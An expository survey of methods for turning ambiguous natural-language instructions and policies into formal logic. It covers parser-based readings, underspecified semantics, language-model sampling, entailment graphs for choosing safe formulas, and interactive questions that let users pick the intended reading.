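Suppose the robot crosses A at second 4, is in B at second 8 and in C at second 15, and never enters A again. This run satisfies the first formula, which requires the robot to avoid A only after reaching B, but violates the second, which requires it to avoid A for all 25 seconds. Any run that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first, because a robot that stays out of A for all 25 seconds also stays out of it for the 15 seconds after reaching B. The second formula, which scored 1 per cent, is therefore more cautious, and a planner that follows it satisfies both readings. A 5 per cent cut-off would discard it, along with every reading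 of the table's last two instructions that avoids A throughout.

A low score doesn't show that few users intended a reading, so it isn't a good reason to drop that reading. Fushimi and colleagues attribute the uneven scores to the parser's parsing preferences, which come from training on other people's sentences. The parser has no information about region A. If A is a wet floor or a group of people, the user almost certainly wants the robot to avoid it on the way to B too, but the scores would be the same if A were a patch of carpet that slows the robot.

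The scores also change with wording that seems to have little to do with what the user wants. The first two instructions in the table both leave open whether the robot may cross A on its way to B. They differ in where they put the time limits and in whether they allow 10 or 15 seconds for C. The score for avoiding A throughout is 0.323 for one and 0.137 for the other. People who write separate time limits may mean the narrower reading more often, but nobody has asked them. Without data on what users mean, the scores are useful for deciding which candidate to show first but much less useful for deciding which to discard.

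### Choices that the templates make

The program keeps the readings that come from attachment, but its templates fix the meaning of each phrase. "Avoid X" always becomes G(I, ¬X), so the robot must stay out of X for the entire interval, even after it has arrived. A user who wants the robot to avoid X only on the way needs the "until" formula that Quartey's thesis uses, and no tree can produce it from these templates. The reference readings don't include that formula either, so the program got a perfect result in the test without producing it. In this respect the method is still single-expert formalisation, except that the expert chooses one meaning for each phrase instead of one formula for each sentence.

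Adding a second template for "avoid" would solve this problem but enlarge the candidate set, and someone would first have to notice the second meaning. Someone would also have to notice different word senses, such as the two kinds of bank, and assumptions that the user leaves unstated. Fushimi and colleagues' templates mostly cover reaching, avoiding, choosing and doing things in order. Their method also needs explicit time limits, and if the parser misreads a sentence, the candidates will be wrong or incomplete.

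Longer sentences can also exceed the program's limit on trees. A sentence with five connectives has 42 bracketings, but the program keeps only 40 trees, some of which may be duplicates. It removes the lowest-scoring trees first, and in the test those tended to be the ones that gave "while avoiding A" the widest scope.

### Storing the readings in one structure

Linguists working on quantifiers ran into the same growth in the number of readings in the 1990s, and some of them stopped listing readings. Bos's *Predicate Logic Unplugged* describes a language for underspecified representations. The method, known as hole semantics, breaks a formula into labelled pieces and leaves a hole wherever the sentence doesn't determine what goes there. Constraints restrict which pieces can fill which holes.

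If we leave out the time limits, which are all [0,10], the running example has three pieces and two holes, h₁ and h₂.

| Label | Piece | Words |
|---|---|---|
| l₁ | F B ∨ h₁ | reach B or … |
| l₂ | h₂ ∧ G ¬A | … while avoiding A |
| l₃ | F C | reach C |

The constraint is that l₃ must end up inside both h₁ and h₂, either directly or as part of a larger piece. Every piece must be used exactly once, which leaves two ways to put them together:

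- Start with l₁, put l₂ into h₁ and l₃ into h₂. The result is F B ∨ (F C ∧ G ¬A), which is φ₁.
- Start with l₂, put l₁ into h₂ and l₃ into h₁. The result is (F B ∨ F C) ∧ G ¬A, which is equivalent to φ₂.

Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh use the same arrangement for a sentence with "don't" and "or", where either word can have the wider scope.

*Minimal Recursion Semantics* (Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues, 2005) presents a related method for large grammars of English. Its structure for "Every dog chases some white cat" has one hole for "every" and one for "some". Filling the holes one way gives the reading that each dog chases some white cat, possibly a different one for each dog. Filling them the other way gives the reading that all the dogs chase the same white cat. Adding "probably" to the sentence raises the number of readings from two to six but adds only one piece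 to the structure.

Copestake and colleagues had machine translation in mind, where the choice of scope usually makes no difference to the translation, so a program can leave the holes open. It can also draw some conclusions without choosing a reading. Reyle's *On Reasoning with Ambiguities* gives rules of inference that work directly on structures of this kind. In the running example, the robot reaches B or C however the holes are filled. But a planner also has to determine whether the robot may cross A on its way to B, and the open structure doesn't contain the answer.

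Attachment is also harder to store than the order of quantifiers. In Copestake and colleagues' system, each grammatical analysis of a sentence has its own structure. If the grammar produces two trees for "while avoiding A", the system needs two structures, unless somebody combines them by hand as in the table above. In *Efficient Construction of Underspecified Semantics under Massive Ambiguity*, Dörre points out that some earlier methods produce representations that grow in proportion to the number of trees, which can grow exponentially. Dörre instead builds one compact representation from a packed form of all the trees, without going through them one at a time.

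### Asking a language model for alternatives

A language model can propose readings that no template covers. Acar and Goldweber give the example of a security policy which states that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. The grammar is clear, but "authenticated" could mean several things. In their example, a language model proposes four formulas:

- Both sides of the connection prove their identity with certificates, and the request carries a signed token that authorises payments.
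- Both sides use certificates, and the request comes from an approved network address.
- Both sides use certificates.
- The request includes valid credentials of any kind.

Finding these candidates takes knowledge of computer security. A parser would return one tree, and its template for "authenticated" would contain whatever meaning the template's author had in mind. The model's list isn't guaranteed to contain what the policy's writer meant. Acar and Goldweber make this a separate assumption, which they call coverage.

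Language models can also miss readings that a parser finds easily. In March 2026, Fushimi and colleagues gave their five ambiguous instructions to ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Thinking), using the same prompt in a new chat for each. Of the 14 formulas the model returned, 11 each matched one of the 14 reference readings. It found every reading for three of the instructions and four of the five for "B, then C or D", but neither of the two for "B, then C".

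Its mistakes were mostly about when a time interval starts. One of its formulas for "B, then C" was

F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15](C ∧ G[0,15]¬A)).

Time for an operator inside F is measured from the moment when F's condition is met. Here G is inside the F for C, so the 15 seconds of avoiding A begin when the robot arrives at C. In the correct formula for the narrow reading, G is outside that F, and the 15 seconds begin at B. Suppose the robot is in B at second 8, in A at second 9 and in C from second 12 onwards. The model's formula is true, even though the robot went through A on its way from B to C, when it was supposed to avoid A.

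The model's other formula for this instruction also requires the robot to avoid A for the first 10 seconds. This makes it look stricter, but it allows the robot to enter A on the way from B to C. A robot that reaches B at second 8 can enter A at second 12 and satisfy the formula, as long as it reaches C at second 15 and then stays out of A for 15 seconds. A user who saw only the English explanation "avoid A on both legs" would have no reason to suspect this.

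The model placed the interval correctly for "B, then C, then D", a longer instruction of the same type. So it could handle this construction, but not reliably. One chat per instruction is too few to estimate how often it fails, and Fushimi and colleagues note that a different prompt could give different results. The comparison also favours their program, because the reference readings follow the conventions of its templates.

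### Why repeated sampling finds few alternatives

A simple way to look for alternative formulas is to have a model formalise the same sentence several times. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses this method to detect ambiguity, which shows up as non-equivalent formulas. The method works only if the model's reading of the sentence varies between attempts.

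Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, found that models mostly don't tell the user when they choose one reading of an ambiguous question. They studied questions that a model translates into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Like a formal specification, a query has an exact meaning, so translating an ambiguous question into one raises the same problem. One example is a question about the average rental price per day of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives (3 + 1)/2 = $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives 6/4 = $1.50.

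Xu and colleagues built 204 tests of this kind. Each has three versions of a request, one that leaves the choice open and one for each reading. They tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two versions of GPT-6 (Sol and Luna). The prompt asked for any important assumptions and for queries for other supported readings. When a model answered both specific versions of a test correctly, it returned both readings for the open version only 15 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model. On 55 of the tests, five samples without explanations included both readings in at most 14 cases for any model, whereas a single response from Sonnet with an explanation included both in 34. Agreement among five samples is therefore weak evidence that a sentence has only one reading.

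When a model missed a reading, it could usually write the right query once asked for that reading specifically. This suggests asking for the readings first and the formulas afterwards. Xu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on AMBROSIA, an existing collection of database questions that includes ambiguities of scope and attachment. The table shows the number of ambiguous questions, out of 90, for which each method found every reading. Precision, measured on questions with only one reading, is the percentage of returned queries that were correct.

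| Method | Sonnet 5.5, all found | Precision | GPT-6 Sol, all found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 26 | 49.1% | 18 | 61.4% |
| The same prompt three times | 31 | 49.0% | 24 | 58.8% |
| List readings, then answer each | 30 | 47.1% | 54 | 43.7% |
| First decide whether there are several readings | 32 | 62.6% | 37 | 66.7% |

Listing possible readings helped GPT-6 Sol a great deal on ambiguous questions but also led the model to invent alternative readings for clear ones. On Xu and colleagues' own tests, the same method with Sonnet found both readings for only 10 of 111 open requests, compared with 64 for a single prompt, because Sonnet rewrote each reading as a short question and lost other requirements.

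The method in the last row first calls the model to list the readings, each as a complete request. If there is only one, the model answers it and stops. Otherwise it answers each in a separate call, and the program runs all the queries and shows identical results only once. This last step is like the merging of formulas in Fushimi and colleagues' program, but less strict, because two queries that give the same result now can differ when the data changes, for example if two people tie for first place. Even at the best figure in the table, 54 out of 90, many questions are still missing a reading.

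### Training models to keep both readings

Part of the reason may be that training data usually pairs each sentence with one formula. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 1,100 sentences about what agents can achieve, alone or in groups, with formulas written by two experts. When a sentence has two admissible readings because of its quantifiers, the reference answer contains a formula for each. One of the paper's illustrations, "Every agent can prevent a breach", is ambiguous in the same way as the sentence about the dogs and the cat.

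Xu and colleagues suggest a training reward that would count an answer to an ambiguous request as correct only if it includes both readings, and would penalise extra readings for a clear request. Without the penalty, a model could score well by adding alternatives to every answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes a single structured response that lists each interpretation with its own answer. Some readings contradict each other, so one blended answer could not be right for both.

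### When there are too many candidates

With a long text, alternative formulas are easy to find. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) translated descriptions of a hardware component that controls communication between parts of a chip. Even the short phrase "signal READY holds" has several plausible formulas, including READY (it holds now), X READY (it holds at the next step) and G READY (it always holds). For one description, GPT-4 produced more than 100,000 different formulas, some plausible and others plainly wrong.

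Numbers like this arise because the choices multiply. If a text has 17 parts and each part has two possible formulas, there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible formulas for the whole text, but only 34 in total for the parts. Mendoza and colleagues therefore have the model split the text into small pieces and translate each one separately. A person accepts, rejects or corrects the translations, and a program assembles the complete formula. For the largest description, which had about 7 × 10¹⁶ candidates, the person checked 96 small translations and had to correct 18 formulas and 11 of the model's splits of the text. The formulas that needed correcting averaged 3 per cent of the length of the full specification, but checking them still required somebody who could read temporal logic.

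## Comparing candidate formulas by logical strength

A solver can shrink a large set of candidate formulas before anyone reads them by finding which ones mean the same thing and which are stronger than others. To compare formulas a and b, it looks for a case that a accepts and b rejects, then for one that b accepts and a rejects. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent and only one needs to be kept. Any case it finds is a witness, a concrete example of how the formulas differ. For φ₁ and φ₂, the shortcut through A is a witness in one direction and there is none in the other, so one formula is stronger.

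### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* presents VERIMED, a tool that applies this check to repeated translations of one requirement. In a test on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, a language model formalised each requirement five times, and a solver compared every pair of the resulting formulas. For 12 of the requirements (18.8 per cent), the five formulas were not all equivalent.

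Many of the disagreements were about whether a range included its endpoints. One pair of requirements sets the limit for air in the blood line at 0.2 mL when the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min" and at 0.3 mL when it is "200 to 400 mL/min". The formulas differed at exactly 200 mL/min. If both ranges include 200, the requirements set two contradictory limits at that flow, and if neither does, they set no limit there.

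VERIMED passes the witnesses to the language model, which rewrites the requirement until five new formalisations agree. The formalisations agreed for all 12 requirements. In the new text, 200 belongs to the lower range, which seems the more cautious choice because the machine then reacts to less air.

Agreement after rewriting doesn't mean the model found the intended meaning. One original requirement has a pump deliver a drug "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version requires "exactly the set rate" and no longer mentions volume, so a hospital that doses by volume would get a consistent formula for a treatment it doesn't use. The paper lists 14 distinct formulas for this requirement, more than five samples can produce, so its counts for single requirements need some caution. VERIMED does show the user the new text for review, but its developers say they did not measure whether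 the formulas match what people intended.

A solver can also compare a model's formula with readings from another source. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built English grammar to derive a sentence's readings in first-order logic, and accepts a formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them. For "Every student read a book", it accepts both the formula in which the students may have read different books and the one in which they all read the same book. If no match is found, it rejects the formula only if it has checked every reading the grammar allows, and otherwise gives no verdict.

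This is a good way to catch encoding errors, but it shows only that a formula matches a possible reading of the sentence. If a similar checker existed for the robot instruction, a translator that chose between φ₁ and φ₂ at random would always pass.

### What the largest cluster shows

Once a program has grouped equivalent formulas into clusters, it can choose the largest cluster, which amounts to a majority vote. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) uses cluster size as one of its two scores, on the grounds that correct formalisations are logically equivalent. That is reasonable for a theorem with one meaning, but not for the robot instruction, because φ₁ and φ₂ both formalise it correctly and are not equivalent.

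Suppose a model writes φ₂ 70 per cent of the time and φ₁ otherwise. In ten samples, φ₂ is the majority about 85 per cent of the time, and in a hundred samples it almost always is. Extra samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to write, but no new information about the user.

Agreement among a model's samples is an imperfect guide to correctness, even for questions with one right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports twelve correlations between how often a model's samples agree and whether the majority answer is correct. All were positive, but none exceeded 0.6. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes earlier research on questions where all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. A detector that looks for disagreement did slightly worse than chance at finding these errors, which is expected because the samples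 all agreed.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that reports disagreement instead of settling it by vote. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models translate a text independently, and the confidence score is the share whose translations are equivalent. When a translation has less support than a threshold set by the customer, the service returns up to two interpretations, with scenarios that show how they differ. But if every model translates the text as φ₂, the score is 1.0 and the customer never sees φ₁.

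Acar and Goldweber give an example where the majority is wrong. They had a model write ten formulas for a rule that all methods in a "stage", a deployed version of a web interface, must have logging enabled. Four formulas required logging for whatever methods the stage has. Another three also required the stage to have at least one method. The remaining three fell into two smaller clusters. The two largest clusters differ only on a stage with no methods, which Acar and Goldweber say AWS should treat as a violation. Majority vote picks the weaker formula by four to three, so a stage with no methods passes.

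### Formulas to enforce and formulas to rely on

Acar and Goldweber choose a formula by strength instead of frequency. The formula does not have to match the intended meaning exactly, and how strong it should be depends on how somebody will use it. A company that enforces a formula by checking configurations before they go into service needs a sufficient one, which accepts only configurations that the intended meaning allows. A customer who relies on a formula and cannot inspect the system needs a necessary one, which is true of every system the intended meaning allows.

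Let s be the intended meaning, let c be the context (the background facts that help determine that meaning), and write ⊨ for "entails". A candidate formula u is sufficient if u ∧ c ⊨ s, and necessary if s ∧ c ⊨ u.

In the robot example, when it is unclear which reading the user meant, a planner can enforce the stronger formula, φ₂. But a cleaner working in region A can rely only on φ₁, which is true under either reading, so the cleaner shouldn't count on the robot staying out.

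### The graph and its two searches

An entailment graph has one vertex for each cluster of equivalent candidates and an edge from u to v whenever u is stronger than v. Acar and Goldweber add "False", which accepts nothing and so entails every candidate, and "True", which accepts everything. A solver builds the graph from the candidates alone, so the graph is the same in every context.

Two formulas describe the difference between the ends of an edge from u to v:

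- The co-residual, v ∧ ¬u, covers the cases that v accepts and u rejects.
- The residual, v ⇒ u ("if v, then u"), is the weakest condition that turns v back into u when added to it.

On the edge from φ₂ to φ₁, the co-residual is F[0,10]A ∧ F[0,10]B, which is true when the robot visits both A and B within the ten seconds. The residual is its negation, so adding "the robot does not visit both A and B" to φ₁ gives φ₂.

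The downward search looks for the weakest sufficient candidates. It starts at "False" and moves from u to v if (v ∧ ¬u) ∧ c ⊨ s, that is, if all the extra cases that v allows are acceptable. v's other cases need no check because u also allows them, and u is already known to be sufficient. The candidates where the search can go no further form the sufficient frontier.

The upward search looks for the strongest necessary candidates. It starts at "True" and moves from v to u if s ∧ c ⊨ (v ⇒ u), that is, if the intended meaning guarantees what u adds to v. It ends at the necessary frontier.

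Let S be the formulas of the sufficient frontier joined by "or", and N those of the necessary frontier joined by "and". The ambiguity residue is

N ∧ ¬S ∧ c.

Any situation the context allows is acceptable if it satisfies S and a violation if it fails N. The residue describes the remaining situations. If no situation satisfies the residue, the context settles the meaning as far as the formulas can express it. Adding candidates or background facts can shrink the residue but never enlarge it.

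For the logging rule, the residue is "the stage has no methods". This is more useful than a numerical measure of disagreement because it identifies what to ask the user. The question can't be worked out from semantic entropy, which measures how evenly the samples are spread over the clusters and is 1.846 bits for the same ten formulas.

A solver cannot run the checks that involve s, because s exists only as an English sentence in a policy. Acar and Goldweber give these checks to a language model, which they call an entailment oracle. The model receives the sentence and context in English, along with the two candidates, and looks for a counterexample. It answers each check five times, and the search moves only if a majority of answers are "yes".

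### The payment rule in two contexts

In Acar and Goldweber's main example, a model proposed four formulas for the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". For every payment request, Token requires certificates and a signed token that authorises payments, while Address requires certificates and an approved network address. Certificates requires only certificates, and Credentials requires valid credentials of any kind. Token and Address each entail Certificates, which entails Credentials. Neither Token nor Address entails the other.

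In one context, the service handles card payments on an open network, where some legitimate requests come from outside any approved list. It must also follow PCI-DSS, the card industry's security standard, which requires proof that a request is authorised for payments. The downward search skips Address because no configuration can satisfy it on such a network. It accepts Token but cannot weaken it to Certificates, since that would let in requests without proof of payment authorisation. The upward search moves from Credentials to Certificates and then to Token, because the oracle judges that the standard requires both the certificates and the token. The two frontiers meet at Token, so the residue, Token ∧ ¬Token ∧ c, is unsatisfiable and the rule has a single meaning in this context.

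In the other context, the only fact is that the service needs defence in depth, meaning at least two independent layers of authentication. Token and Address are both sufficient. Neither can be weakened to Certificates, which provides just one layer. In the upward direction, the search reaches Certificates and stops, because the rule calls for some second layer without specifying which. The residue is

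Certificates ∧ ¬Token ∧ ¬Address ∧ c.

Acar and Goldweber derive a question for the policy's writer from this: must the second layer be a token or an approved address, or would any independent layer be enough?

The residue also contains a case that this question doesn't clearly cover. Suppose half the requests carry a token but come from unapproved addresses, and the other half come from approved addresses but carry no token. Every request has two layers, but neither Token nor Address is true of all requests. A fifth candidate that allows either layer on each request would shrink the residue by letting the search accept this system.

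It also seems doubtful that Certificates is necessary, because a secret key plus an approved address would be two layers without certificates. In the example, the oracle answers that defence in depth implies at least one strong mechanism such as certificates. If that is wrong, a customer who relies on Certificates is assuming too much, and the question to the policy's writer omits a real possibility.

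### How often the choices were safe

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules about AWS resources, with ten formulas for each. For 44 rules, all ten formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, a human expert deployed configurations to AWS to see which ones it accepted, then judged the formula that each method selected.

They compared the graph with majority vote and with Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model is given all the candidates at once and picks the most consistent one. They also tried the oracle without the graph, having it judge whether each candidate as a whole was sufficient. The program then returned the weakest one the oracle accepted. "Unsafe" means the chosen formula allows a violation.

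| Method | Matches expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | No formula chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same oracle, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The graph was safe in all 20 cases, while majority vote was unsafe in 25 per cent and Universal Self-Consistency in 10 per cent. The safety advantage over Universal Self-Consistency could be luck, because a method that is unsafe 10 per cent of the time would still be safe in all 20 cases about 12 per cent of the time. The number of exact matches, 18 against 10, is stronger evidence that the graph helps.

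Results from the version without the graph suggest why. For three of the rules, the oracle accepted a weak candidate but rejected a stronger one that entails it. These answers are inconsistent, because if the weak formula is sufficient, so is every stronger one. The oracle seems to answer questions about the difference between two formulas, which are narrower, more reliably than questions about a whole formula.

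The comparison is not quite even, though. In theory, the downward search starts at "False" and queries the oracle about each of the strongest candidates. Acar and Goldweber's program skips these queries and treats the strongest candidates as sufficient, so it always returns something. The version without the graph had to query the oracle about them, which may account for some of the six cases where it chose nothing.

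This shortcut caused errors in a larger test. Acar and Goldweber added altered versions of the 64 rules and obtained 152 statements whose candidate formulas were not all equivalent. A language model reviewed the graph's selections and flagged 13, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 13 were too weak. In ten of these cases, no candidate was sufficient. The theory requires the program to report this, but it returned a formula anyway. The other three were errors by the oracle. The program's output was therefore safe in at most 139 of 152 cases (91.4 per cent). If it had declined to answer in the ten cases, the figure would be at most 149 (98.0 per cent).

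These figures are upper limits because nobody checked the selections that the reviewing model did not flag, and that model is lenient. In the smaller study, it approved 75 per cent of the selections made by majority vote, while the expert approved 44 per cent.

Safety alone is also easy to achieve by joining all the candidates with "and". The resulting formula is at least as strong as each candidate, and in the larger test it was never weaker than the formulas the oracle had certified. But it may reject good configurations, or every configuration if the candidates conflict.

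### What the guarantee assumes

Acar and Goldweber prove that the selected formulas are safe if the oracle never accepts a false check. The proof does not require the intended meaning to be among the candidates. If φ₁ were the only candidate and the user meant φ₂, the search would stay at "False" and report that it had found no sufficient formula. The formulas also remain safe if the oracle wrongly rejects a check, but the search then stops early, with a formula that is stricter than necessary to enforce or less informative to rely on.

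False acceptances matter, so the researchers estimated how often they happen. They treated the expert's formula as the intended meaning in the 20 cases and had a solver redo the 30 checks that the oracle had accepted. Twenty-two acceptances were right, one was wrong, and the solver could not decide the other seven because they depended on facts stated only in English. One error in 23 is a low rate, but the sample is small, and the estimate depends on the expert's formula being correct.

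A single expert wrote the formula. The deployments provide independent evidence when AWS rejects a configuration, but if AWS would accept it under either reading, they cannot show which reading the rule's author wanted.

One of the oracle's three errors in the larger test came from an ambiguous sentence. The rule concerned program code written directly into a configuration file and ended with "(Node.js and Python only)". The oracle read these words as limiting the rule to those two languages, so it accepted a formula that doesn't restrict code in other languages. But AWS allows such code only in Node.js and Python. Acar and Goldweber say the oracle's reading is defensible given the text.

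The same could happen with the robot. An oracle that attaches "while avoiding A" to "reach C" will accept the step from φ₂ to φ₁ because, on its reading, the extra runs that pass through A on the way to B are all acceptable. The theorem then guarantees safety for that reading, which doesn't help a user who meant φ₂. Using one model throughout makes this more likely. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the candidates, served as the oracle and reviewed the selections in the larger test, so a misreading at one stage could easily recur at the next.

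Somebody still has to interpret the sentence, but the graph divides that task into small questions about specific cases. A person who knows the intended meaning could answer these questions instead of the model.

### Assertions with no single formal counterpart

In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) compare candidate formulas by testing them on a program. An assertion is a statement about what a piece of code does, such as "the result is positive". Liu and colleagues point out that an assertion like this may have no single formal counterpart, since people use "positive" for both x > 0 and x ≥ 0.

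The tool Monty has a language model write several formal assertions and tests each one by running the code on automatically generated inputs. A model also translates each assertion back into English and compares it with the original sentence, clause by clause, to check that nothing is missing or added. Monty discards assertions with low scores, then keeps the best one that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates. If both exist, Monty finds a case where they differ and asks the user about it.

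Keeping both candidate formulas avoids a bias towards weak ones. Since x > 0 entails x ≥ 0, code that satisfies the stronger assertion also satisfies the weaker one. If only one of them passes the tests, it must be x ≥ 0. A tool that assumes the code is correct will therefore choose the weaker reading, and if returning 0 is the bug, the assertion will not catch it.

Monty can still discard one interpretation. If a method currently never returns a value below 5, both assertions pass, so Monty keeps only the higher-scoring one without asking a question. The difference between them matters only when someone changes the code so that it can return 0.

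Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 assertions for 22 Java classes, counting an answer as correct if it was equivalent to a single reference formula. On the main set of 416, the first answer from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, was correct 75.0 per cent of the time. With Monty, 91.6 per cent of the assertions returned were correct, though some tasks produced none. Stronger models gained less. On a subset of 96, Claude Opus 4.8's first answer was correct 87 times, compared with 88 with Monty.

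The experiment provides little evidence about the questions to users, because a language model wrote the sentences in the main set from the reference formulas, and few of them led Monty to two rival assertions. With each of the two models tested on the full set, Monty produced a question with a correct assertion among its two options in only nine tasks. A program with access to the reference formula answered in place of a user. Monty ended with the correct assertion in all nine tasks with one model and in seven of nine with the other.

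## Letting the user choose between readings

Unlike the program that answered Monty's questions, a person has only a perhaps vague idea of what they want. They have to use a display to work out how the candidate formulas differ. The display can restate each formula in words, show a run that some candidates allow and others forbid, or list each phrase of the sentence beside its translation.

### Restating the formulas in words

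A program can translate each candidate back into English and ask the user which version is right. This fails if the restatement is as ambiguous as the original sentence. Both φ₁ and φ₂ could come back as "Reach B or C within 10 seconds and avoid A", and users would agree to it whichever reading they had in mind. A useful restatement has to mention the case on which the candidates differ:

- φ₁: The robot may pass through A as long as it reaches B in time. If it reaches only C, it must stay out of A.
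- φ₂: The robot must stay out of A for all ten seconds, wherever it goes.

A program that restates each formula separately won't necessarily mention a trip through A to B. To do that reliably, it needs both formulas as input, or a witness from a solver.

Some tools restate formulas in structured English, a restricted language in which every phrase has a fixed translation into logic. Readers may still find the phrases ambiguous. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) uses a structured English called FRETish, in which "upon p" means the moment when p first becomes true and "whenever p" means every time p is true. Someone who hasn't learned this convention could easily take the two phrases as synonyms.

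Restatements can also show a user that something is missing. Take the requirement "If the driver brakes, the autopilot must turn off", with b for "the driver is braking" and a for "the autopilot is on". Suppose language models propose three formulas.

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| G(b → ¬a) | The autopilot is off at every step at which the driver is braking |
| G(b → X ¬a) | The autopilot is off one step after every step at which the driver is braking |
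| G(b → F ¬a) | Whenever the driver brakes, the autopilot is off then or at some later step |

A user might answer that none of these is right. All three allow the autopilot to come back on by itself soon after the driver releases the brake, and the user wants it to stay off. Writing r for "the driver presses the autopilot button", there are at least two ways to revise the formula:

G(b → G ¬a)

G(b → (¬a ∧ X((¬a U r) ∨ G ¬a)))

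Once the driver brakes, the upper formula requires the autopilot to stay off for the rest of the drive. The lower one requires it to stay off until the driver presses the button at a later step. If the driver brakes only at step 3 and presses the button at step 8, and the autopilot comes on at step 8, the upper formula is false and the lower one is true.

The original sentence specifies when the autopilot must turn off, but not when it may turn on again. If the user had just picked the best of the three candidates, nobody would have asked about turning it back on.

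The software development tool Kiro turns ambiguities and contradictions into two-option questions for the user, then updates the requirement to match the answer. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, language models and solvers produce the findings, and users never see the logic. However, all three original candidates for the brake requirement were wrong, so a two-option question needs a way to reject both options. Kiro also lets a language model answer instead of the user, and then a model is again choosing the reading.

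### Showing a run instead

People can judge a single run without reading any formula. A program could draw the shortcut on a map and ask the user whether the robot may take it. "Yes" rules out φ₂ and "no" rules out φ₁. Asking about the detour would not help, because both formulas allow it.

Ruling out one candidate doesn't confirm the other. Users who want the robot to avoid A only until it reaches B will reject the shortcut, and the program will then choose φ₂, which is too strict for them. A second run, in which the robot enters A only after reaching B, would reveal the problem, because these users would accept it and neither formula fits both answers. But φ₁ allows this run and φ₂ forbids it, just as with the shortcut, so a program that assumes one of its candidates is correct won't show it.

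Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, use runs as questions in LtlTalk, a tool for instructing a simulated robot. The robot moves on a grid of wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured items. In their example, the user types "take one red item from (7,4)", then steers the robot to show what this means. LtlTalk finds several formulas that are true of the demonstration:

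- Pick up one red item at (7, 4).
- Pick up one item of any colour there.
- Pick up every red item there.
- Pick up every red item there, after crossing a wet tile.

To tell these formulas apart, LtlTalk generates new worlds. In one, the only item at (7, 4) is a green triangle, and the robot takes it. The user rejects this, which eliminates "any colour". The next world has two red items, and the robot takes one without getting wet. The user accepts this, which eliminates both formulas with "every" and leaves the right one.

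LtlTalk also learns from where the demonstration ends. It assumes that people stop once the task is done, so it treats every shorter version of the demonstration as a failure. Over five runs on each of ten tasks, LtlTalk found the target formula 38 times out of 50 with this assumption and 16 times without it.

The questions also helped, since the target was the top-ranked candidate in only 15 of the 50 runs before LtlTalk asked any. LtlTalk needed an average of 2.4 questions to finish. In the 12 unsuccessful runs, the target was not among the five candidates, so no question could have led to it. Gavran and colleagues checked the results against formulas they had written in advance, and they report no study with ordinary users.

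One of the failures involved an instruction to get one item from (1, 2) "and one from (3, 1)". Even after Gavran and colleagues raised the formula size limit enough to include the right answer, LtlTalk returned a formula that requires the robot to collect the items in that order. That formula and the other candidates were all consistent with the single demonstration. The dialogue ended with one formula, as successful dialogues do, so a user would have had no sign of the error. A second demonstration fixed the problem.

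### Choosing which question to ask

If n candidates are equally likely, the best yes/no question splits them in half. Since k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates, finding the right one takes about log₂ n questions, which is 3 for 8 candidates and 10 for 1,000. LtlTalk instead compares its two top-ranked candidates. This guarantees only that each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so it could need as many as n − 1 questions.

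A run that splits the candidates in half doesn't always exist. It does if the candidates form a chain in which each entails the next, because some run satisfies the weaker half and violates the stronger half. But if no run satisfies more than one candidate, halving is impossible. For example, suppose the first candidate says that an alarm sounds only at step 1, the second says that it sounds only at step 2, and so on. Each run the user rejects then eliminates only one candidate, so an unlucky user has to reject nearly as many runs as there are candidates.

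When the candidates have different probabilities, it is better to split the probability in half than the number of formulas. Let p be the total probability of the candidates that allow a run. The expected information gain from asking about that run is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The gain from asking about a run is 1 bit when p, the total probability of the candidates that allow it, is ½, and 0 when all the candidates agree about the run. Suppose four candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. A run that only the first two allow has p = 0.75 and a gain of 0.81 bits. A run that only the first allows has p = 0.5 and a gain of 1 bit, so it is the better question even though it splits the candidates one against three. If the program always asks about the most probable remaining candidate, it needs 1.75 questions on average, compared with 2 if it always splits the candidates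 two against two, though the user sometimes has to answer 3.

This calculation depends on the probabilities. With the scores from Fushimi and colleagues' parser, a question about the shortcut would yield H(0.677) = 0.91 bits. For the instruction to reach B and then C while avoiding A, where the scores were 0.990 and 0.010, the same kind of question would yield only 0.08 bits. A program that asks only when the gain is high would ask about the first instruction but not the second, yet in both cases the answer determines whether the robot may cross A on its way to B. Information gain also doesn't measure the harm a mistake could do. If people are working in A, a 1 per cent chance that the user wants the robot to stay out may be reason enough to ask.

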